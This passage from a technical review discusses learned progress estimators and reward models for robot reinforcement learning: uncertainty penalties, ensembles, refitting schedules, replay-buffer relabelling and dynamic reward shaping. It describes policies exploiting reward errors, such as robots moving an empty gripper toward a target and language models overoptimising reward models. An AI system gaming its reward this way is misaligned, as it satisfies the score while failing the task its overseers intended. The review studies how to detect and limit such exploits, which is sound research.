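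Holding the score can leave it too high when the robot loses progress. If a cup slips from the gripper and the resulting images are unfamiliar, the running score may stay where it was before the slip.

The check is also much stricter at the start of a task. Estimates of 0.08 and 0.12 get a weight of 0.04, while estimates of 0.88 and 0.92, which are just as far apart, get a weight of 0.96. Tan and colleagues intend this because they consider precise guidance most important early on. But an unskilled policy spends most of its time in the early states, where small disagreements could hide its first real progress.

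In simulation, the full system reached a success rate of 81.0%, compared with 79.9% for reinforcement learning with a reward only at the end. It learned faster, though, taking 395 rollouts instead of 560 to reach 80% of its final success rate. The gain was much larger on real robots, at 95.2% against 68.0%. However, the published settings list a sensitivity value only for the simulated experiments, so it is unclear whether the check contributed to the real-robot gain.

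The ablations don't isolate the effect of the check. Replacing an average of three progress estimates with a single estimate lowered success on three real-robot tasks from 85.0% to between 62.5% and 70.0%, which is evidence for averaging. Skipping the step of adapting the model to one demonstration of the new task lowered success to 63.2%. Tan and colleagues report that the unadapted model sometimes rewarded poor actions, so the single demonstration corrected errors that an uncertainty penalty could at best have avoided.

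### Distance from the expert's data

Another substitute measures how far an image is from the demonstrations. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, use a vision-language model to divide expert videos into K stages, such as approaching, grasping and placing. They then train one network to recognise the stage and another to estimate progress within it. Both are frozen during policy training. The reward is

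(stage number + progress within the stage) / K,

and it is 1 when the robot completes the task.

To judge familiarity, they compare the network's internal features for the current image, h, with the expert's average features, m. The Mahalanobis distance d between them is given by

d² = (h − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − m),

where Σ describes how the expert's features vary together. The formula measures distance in units of the expert's own variation. If expert grippers varied by 10 cm along the drawer's path but only 0.5 cm sideways, a gripper 5 cm further along would be half a unit away, and one 5 cm to the side would be ten units away.

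As the distance grows, the reward relies less on the progress network and more on the labels of the nearest expert frames. Beyond a threshold, progress within the stage counts as zero. A separate detector reconstructs recent images and resets the stage number to zero if its reconstruction error is too large. With four stages, a robot halfway through stage 2 normally earns 2.5/4, or 0.63. Crossing the distance threshold reduces that to 0.50, while a stage reset removes at least the 0.50 that came from the stage number.

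The published formula for the mixing weight doesn't match its description. The progress network gets the weight 1/(1 + e^(κd)), where κ is a positive constant. This weight is 0.5 for an image at the centre of the expert data, where d = 0, and falls as d grows, so the nearest expert frames always supply at least half the estimate. According to the text, the network's estimate dominates near the expert data, which would require a different formula.

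The system trained policies from scratch on 14 simulated tasks and beat two rewards based on image similarity on all of them. On three tasks in the ManiSkill simulator, it compares as follows with a hand-written reward:

| Task | Learned reward | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pull a cube | 95.9% | 95.5% |
| Push a cube | 94.3% | 93.1% |
| Pick up a cube | 63.2% | 96.1% |

These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, which makes every method look better. The learned reward also includes a true success signal, although that signal alone produced success rates of 1% or less. A frozen estimator with these safeguards can train good policies. Yang and colleagues did not test the system without its distance measure or its reconstruction detector, so we don't know how much the safeguards contributed.

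They did remove a different component, a small network that must confirm a stable grasp before the stage number can advance. Without it, policies on two tasks often moved towards the target with an empty gripper or dropped the object on the way. This variant kept the detectors for unfamiliar images, which evidently did not prevent the exploit. An image of an empty gripper near an object differs from one of a successful grasp in only a few pixels, so the nearest expert frame is likely to show a real grasp, whose label would match the false score.

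### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

An ensemble has the same weakness. If five networks are trained on the same 100 clean drawer openings, all five can learn to estimate progress from the arm's pose. When the arm makes the opening movement without holding the handle, they may all score it at about 0.8. The penalty is then close to zero because the scores barely differ.

The size of this problem depends on how much of the error the networks share. Suppose each network's score has an error with a standard deviation of 0.1, part of it common to all five and the rest independent:

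| Shared part of the error variance | Typical error of the average score | Typical spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.045 | 0.100 |
| Half | 0.077 | 0.071 |
| Three quarters | 0.089 | 0.050 |
| All | 0.100 | 0 |

As the networks share more of their error, their average becomes less accurate while the penalty shrinks. Adding networks barely helps, since if they share three quarters of the error variance, the average of even an unlimited number would have a typical error of 0.087. Training the policy increases the problem because it favors high scores with a low spread, and so favors errors on which the networks agree.

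In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues scored language model answers with an ensemble of reward models, using either the lowest score or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. When they used these scores to pick the best of many sampled answers, both rules almost eliminated overoptimisation. With reinforcement learning, the rules reduced it, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. These results held even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

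Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less encouraging conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*. Their reward models performed similarly on familiar data but gave very different rewards once training had changed the language model's answers. Ensembles again reduced overoptimisation, and they worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in the final stage of training. But some exploits still worked against every ensemble because all the members made similar mistakes.

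Most progress estimators for robots start from a single pretrained vision network, so an ensemble of them would normally be the weaker kind of ensemble. The wrong-drawer failure could plausibly be a shared error. If Robometer's training data rarely contrast two drawers of the same cabinet, five copies trained on those data would probably all miss the difference, though this is a guess until someone trains them.

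Information that the members lack can correct such an error. In a test by Tan and colleagues on 180 real attempts, a model with one camera view classified 83.9% of the outcomes correctly, and one with several views classified 92.8% correctly. They attribute the improvement to moments when the robot's hand hides the object. Every member of an ensemble of single-view models would have the same blind spot.

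### What caution costs

A penalty also discourages the policy from trying useful behaviour that the expert never showed. With a frozen ensemble, this penalty never shrinks, because the five networks' predictions for a new route differ just as much after a thousand successful uses as they did the first time.

Refitting can reduce the disagreement because all the networks learn from the new frames, but the effect on the reward depends on the labels. If every rollout frame has a target of zero, the networks all learn to score the new route near zero, which removes the reward along with the penalty. Accurate labels would remove the penalty and keep the score.

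The form of the penalty matters too. The reward used by Lee and colleagues penalizes uncertainty at every step, so a route with 20 uncertain steps receives twice the penalty of one with 10, even if both end in the same well-understood state. A designer could instead subtract λ times the spread from each score and reward the policy for the change in this cautious score. The intermediate penalties would then cancel, leaving only the uncertainty at the start and end. With λ = 1 and a final state on which the networks agree, a new route would incur no overall penalty, although its first uncertain step would still look unattractive to a policy that had never completed the route.

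This would weaken the protection during an attempt, but a missed grasp at the end would still lose reward if the networks' estimates for it differed.

### Using disagreement to choose what to refit on

The estimator has the most to learn from frames with high disagreement, so disagreement can help select data for refitting. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), for example, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write answers that one reward model scores highly but on which other reward models disagree. They then retrain the reward model with these answers as bad examples. They report that the retrained model was harder to exploit and made later training more stable.

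A robot's rollouts could supply similar examples without a separate search, because training already pushes the policy toward high scores. An engineer could apply push-back only to frames where the mean score and the spread are both high, instead of to every frame. Successful frames that resemble the expert's would have a low spread and keep their scores, which would reduce false negatives. The variance predicted by Ayalew and colleagues' network would be a poor way to choose these frames, because it measures label noise.

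LfCD-GRIP's dropout test does the reverse, using low variance to decide which of the policy's frames can keep a progress label. In both cases, the variance identifies doubtful frames but not their correct labels. A valid new route and a missed grasp can have the same variance, so automatic push-back would lower both scores. A person or a reliable success test would have to tell them apart.

That checking could require far fewer labels if frames are selected by ensemble disagreement. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 high-scoring frames in a batch are overrated, and the ensemble disagrees strongly on 100 of the 1,000, including 40 of the overrated ones. A person who labels those 100 frames would find 40 errors, compared with about five in a random sample of 100.

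The other ten errors, on which the networks agree, would never be selected. But if the policy learns to exploit them, they become more common. Once they make up a quarter of the high-scoring frames, a random sample of 20 of those frames would contain about five of the errors. An engineer can therefore use most of the labels on frames with high disagreement and a few on frames drawn at random.

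## How often should an estimator be refit, and what must change with it?

An engineer can refit the estimator after every few policy updates, or keep it fixed while the policy trains for a round and refit it between rounds. Frequent refits correct an exploit sooner, while rounds give the policy a steadier reward and leave people time to label its attempts. After a refit on either schedule, the rewards stored from earlier rollouts and the critic's predictions still reflect the old estimator's scores.

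Published schedules differ widely. *ProgAgent* refits at every training step, between collecting rollouts and updating the policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) refits every 4,000 steps of practice, or about 250 times in a run of a million steps. Its estimator learns from a small vision-language model that compares pairs of images from the policy's rollouts and picks the one closer to the goal. The algorithm of Ayalew and colleagues has a setting for the refit interval, but the paper gives no value for it.

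### Correcting an error sooner or later

Suppose the estimator overrates a missed grasp that makes up 1% of rollouts, and each policy update multiplies the odds of that failure by 1.1. The policy's behaviour at the next refit depends on how long it has trained on the wrong score:

| Policy updates before the refit | Missed grasps as a share of rollouts |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6% |
| 50 | 54% |
| 100 | 99% |

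After ten updates, the failure is still rare, so 100 rollouts give the estimator only about three examples to learn from. After 50 updates, there are plenty of examples, but the policy misses the grasp more than half the time. Even if the refit corrects the score completely, the policy still has to unlearn the behaviour. If each later update multiplies the odds of a miss by 0.9, getting the miss rate back to 1% takes about 45 updates.

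One refit may not be enough to correct an error. Push-back with β = 0.9 needs three complete refits to lower the progress estimate for a missed grasp from 0.80 to below 0.60. That takes 30 policy updates if the refits are ten updates apart, and 150 if they are 50 apart. When refits are far apart, it therefore works better to use labels that can correct an error in a single refit, such as a person's judgement of each attempt.

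Rounds have an advantage for the critic. Suppose an arm holds a state that scores 0.7, the reward is a level reward and the discount is 0.99 per step. The critic should predict a total of 70. If a refit lowers the score to 0.4, the correct prediction drops to 40. The critic gets there slowly, because each update combines the new reward with the critic's own old prediction for the next step:

new prediction = 0.4 + 0.99 × old prediction.

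After ten updates the prediction is still about 67, and it takes roughly 230 updates to fall to 43. In a long round, the critic has time to catch up before the next refit.

With frequent refits, the score usually changes less each time. If the same drop from 0.7 to 0.4 is spread evenly over 300 updates, the critic's prediction is never more than 10 too high, but it is still about 9 too high at the end. After a single drop, the error would start at 30 and shrink to 1.5 over the same 300 updates. Frequent refits therefore avoid a sudden large error, but the critic's predictions lag behind for as long as the scores keep changing.

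Neither Ayalew and colleagues nor Müller and Kudenko compared different refit intervals, so the best interval has not been measured for either method. Müller and Kudenko did vary the number of image pairs labelled before each refit. Five pairs gave the worst results on all four tasks they tested, while 10, 20 and 40 pairs did about equally well. An engineer who refits often therefore needs enough new labels for each refit.

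### Stored rewards and the critic

Suppose a replay buffer holds a movement and the reward it earned. The image before the movement scored 0.50 and the image after it scored 0.70. A refit lowers the two scores to 0.45 and 0.40. Relabelling means recalculating the stored reward with the new scores:

| Reward | Stored value | Value after relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Level reward | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Difference reward | 0.20 | −0.05 |

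The difference reward now treats the movement as a setback instead of progress. Unless the stored rewards are relabelled, the critic keeps learning that the movement is progress, and new rollouts correct this only slowly. If the buffer holds 90 old copies of the movement and 10 new ones, the average difference reward is still 0.175.

Müller and Kudenko recalculate all the shaping rewards in their buffer after every refit. The buffer holds 200,000 transitions, so at their refit interval an old reward would otherwise stay in it through 50 refits.

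Stale rewards also weaken push-back. In the earlier example, the score of the missed grasp falls below 0.60 at the third refit. But if the policy adds the same number of missed grasps to the buffer between refits and nobody relabels them, their average stored reward doesn't fall below 0.60 until after the sixth refit. The critic learns from that average, so the policy keeps its incentive to miss for about twice as long.

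Relabelling comes from research on learning from human preferences. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) trained simulated robots with a reward model that learned from comparisons between pairs of short clips. An earlier method (Christiano and colleagues, 2017) trained the policy only on recent rollouts, which copes better with a changing reward but needs many more rollouts. PEBBLE reuses old rollouts and relabels the whole replay buffer each time the reward model changes. Relabelling also lets the policy learn from rollouts that the robot collected while exploring, before any comparisons were available.

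They tested relabelling by training a four-legged robot to walk with and without it, using 1,400 comparisons and ten runs for each version. Relabelling improved performance substantially. The comparisons came from a program that knew the true reward, so the reward model learned from reliable labels. Push-back doesn't have such labels, and relabelling would spread its mistakes as quickly as its corrections. If a refit wrongly lowers the score of a successful grasp, relabelling lowers the reward for every stored example of that grasp.

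An alternative is to calculate rewards whenever the algorithm draws a batch, instead of storing them in the buffer. The published algorithm of Ayalew and colleagues seems to do this, since it draws stored rollouts and then updates the policy with the estimator's reward, though the paper doesn't discuss relabelling. Which method takes less computation depends on the refit interval. With a buffer of 200,000 images and batches of 512, relabelling the whole buffer takes as much computation as calculating the level rewards for about 390 batches, so relabelling takes less only if refits are further apart than that. A difference reward requires two scores for each transition in a batch, which roughly halves this threshold.

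*ProgAgent* avoids most stale rewards because its policy learns from the latest rollouts. But to prevent forgetting, it also stores selected movements from earlier tasks, each with an advantage, which estimates how much better the movement was than the policy's usual behaviour. These advantages depend on the estimator that scored the movements, so refitting the estimator makes them stale unless the algorithm recalculates them.

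Relabelling does not update the critic. In the example of the arm holding a state, relabelling can immediately change every stored reward from 0.7 to 0.4, while the critic still predicts a return of 70. One precaution is to train the critic on relabelled data for a while before using it to update the policy again.

Thresholds can also become outdated. If an engineer added push-back with β = 0.9 to Tan and colleagues' system, the score of a finished task would settle at about 0.91 once the policy finished as often as the expert. The completion reward requires a score of 0.95, so the robot would complete the task without receiving the reward.

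### Shaping with a changing potential

Potential-based shaping, which adds a discounted difference reward to a true reward, leaves the best policy unchanged when the potential is fixed. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this can also hold while the potential changes. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ has to be

γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

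where t is the time the agent arrived in s and t′ is the time it arrived in s′. Each state's potential is therefore the one it had when the agent entered it, even if the potential changes before the agent leaves.

Suppose a refit lowers a state's potential from 0.7 to 0.4 while an arm is in that state. Entering the state added γ × 0.7 to the total. Leaving it one step later subtracts the potential, discounted by one further step. If the agent uses the old potential, it subtracts γ × 0.7 and the two terms cancel. If it uses the new one, it subtracts only γ × 0.4, and the arm has gained 0.3γ just for being in that state during the refit.

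If we use the scores from arrival, the total is the true return minus Φ(s₀, t₀), the first state's potential on arrival. The best movement stays the same, for the same reason as with a fixed potential.

Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a maze where the shortest route takes 41 steps. Each step gave a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gave 100. In one version, every state the agent entered received a new random potential between 0 and 50. In another, the potential was random between 0 and the distance to the goal, which tended to draw the agent away from the goal. The potentials never settled, but across 100 repetitions of 1,000 attempts each, the agents still learned the shortest route, though they took longer than agents without shaping.

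Relabelling breaks the condition as stated, because it replaces the scores from the time of each visit. It satisfies the older condition instead, because all the rewards in the buffer now come from one potential, which stays fixed until the next refit. Keeping the original scores would not reliably preserve the cancellation in a replay buffer, because the proof applies to one unbroken sequence of visits and a buffer mixes movements from different times. For example, an old movement into a state might be stored with a potential of 0.7 for that state, and newer movements out of it with a potential of 0.4. If the critic combines the old movement with what it has learned from the newer ones, the two potentials don't cancel.

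After relabelling, the critic can still misestimate the value of movements for a while. If V is the best true return from a state, a critic trained with the old potential of 0.7 predicts V − 0.7 for that state. The relabelled reward for entering the state includes γ × 0.4, from the new potential. These sum to γ(V − 0.3) instead of γV, so the movement into the state looks about 0.3 worse than it is. The error disappears once the critic learns to predict V − 0.4. Until then, it can change the ranking of two movements whose true values are close.

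A potential that depends on the action can also cause problems. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a later method that converts any reward into a changing potential based on both the state and the action. The paper reports that Behboudian and colleagues (2022) showed this conversion can change the best policy. With such a potential, the amount subtracted at the start can differ between actions. An estimator that scores only images doesn't have this particular problem.

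As with a fixed potential, all these results assume a true reward underneath. *ProgAgent* claims that its reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but its formula uses the change in potential as the entire reward. If the rollout stops after T steps and the final potential counts, the total is

γᵀΦ(o_T) − Φ(o₀).

The reward increases with the final score, so it can teach a policy to make progress, but the shaping theorem does not rule out the policy learning to reach final states that the estimator scores too high.

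Müller and Kudenko keep a true reward, which is 1 for each step in which the object is at its goal. They keep the potential below 0.9 so that it stays smaller than the reward for reaching the goal. Their vision-language model labelled pairs of images poorly. On four Meta-World tasks, it picked the right image between 48% and 59% of the time, and always choosing the same position would have been right 49.5% of the time.

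Even so, policies learned faster with shaping than with the true reward alone on the five main tasks, with five runs for each method. Adding the learned score directly to the true reward interfered with learning on three of those tasks. In a separate door-opening test, policies still learned the task when the researchers deliberately reversed every label, though some runs with mostly wrong labels started more slowly than those without shaping.

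These results support using a refitted estimator as a potential when a true reward is available, but they do not show that changing the potential is harmless to learning. Müller and Kudenko warn that frequent changes to the shaping reward may hinder convergence.

### Refitting a robot's value function in rounds

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, uses rounds in a method called RECAP. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, apply it to a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and an instruction and produces a robot's movements. The method first trains the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. It then repeats three steps, once or several times for each task:

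1. The robot attempts the task. People record whether each attempt succeeded and can take over to correct mistakes.
2. The researchers retrain a value function on all the data collected so far.
3. They use the new value function to estimate the advantage of every recorded action, then retrain the policy on the actions together with a label that marks which ones were better.

The value function is similar to a progress estimator. It predicts the steps left until success as a fraction of the task's maximum length, on a scale from −1 to 0, where 0 means the task is complete. Its labels come from the rest of each attempt, so a successful attempt by the policy counts as a success. If the arm reaches the same grip in ten attempts and seven succeed, the value of that grip reflects all ten outcomes. Push-back would lower the grip's targets in all ten.

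This kind of estimator also has to change when the policy becomes faster. Suppose a task can last 2,000 steps, and human operators usually need another 600 steps to finish folding a half-folded shirt, so the correct value is −600/2,000, or −0.30. If the trained policy needs only 300 more steps, the correct value for its attempts is −0.15, and a value function trained equally on both would predict about −0.23. A frozen value function would become outdated here even if all its predictions were correct at the start.

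In the third step, a form of relabelling, Amin and colleagues keep the earlier demonstrations, corrections and attempts but use the new value function to judge which recorded actions were good. The policy learns from both good and bad actions, each labelled as such, and the label it is given when it runs determines which kind it produces.

On some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and assembling boxes, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. These runs tested reliability for much longer than the 20 or so trials common in robot learning. But the gains come from the whole method, including human corrections and further training of the policy on its own attempts, so they don't measure how much worse the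 robot would have done with the original value function.

### Which data to keep and where to restart the policy

The closest systematic study of refitting in rounds uses language models. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a language model for four rounds. In each round, the current model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a much larger reward model chose the better answer in place of a person. They trained a small reward model on these choices, then trained the language model on the small model's scores for 6,000 steps. They judged the results with the larger reward model and ran most versions with eight random seeds.

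They compared three ways of choosing the reward model's data: using only the latest round, pooling all the rounds, and sampling from all the rounds while keeping the total size constant. Pooling helped by far the most. It resembles keeping old negatives in the replay buffer, which can damp the cycles described earlier. But pooling also provides more labels, which may explain part of the improvement. By the fourth round, the pooled set contains all 4,000 labelled pairs, including 1,000 from the latest policy, while a fixed-size sample drawn equally from all the rounds contains only about 250 from each.

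Pooling makes each refit take more compute. Over four rounds, the reward model trains on 10,000 pairs, counting repeats, instead of 4,000. Pooling also makes the latest failures a smaller share of the training data, as a large replay buffer does. In the fourth round, the latest data still make up a quarter of the pool, but an engineer who refits often may need to give recent rollouts more weight.

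Wolf and colleagues also compared starting points for the policy in each round and found that restarting from the original policy was the most robust. Continuing from the latest policy, or from a mixture of earlier ones, often failed to undo overoptimisation from the first rounds. In the example at the start of this section, continuing after 50 updates would start the next round with missed grasps in 54% of rollouts, compared with 1% after restarting.

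Restarting the policy also discards what it learned correctly, and Wolf and colleagues found that restarting limited how far the policy could improve. The loss is greater for a real robot, which has to repeat its practice physically. A possible compromise is to restart the policy but keep its old rollouts, relabel them with the new estimator and train on them before the robot practises again. RECAP shows that a robot policy can learn from old attempts with updated labels, but it does not test this as a remedy for an exploit.

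Over successive rounds, the reward models became more accurate and overoptimisation decreased, but for most versions performance improved little after the third round. Some overoptimisation remained in every version after the fourth round, even though the judge's labels for the new answers were consistent throughout and much better than those push-back provides.
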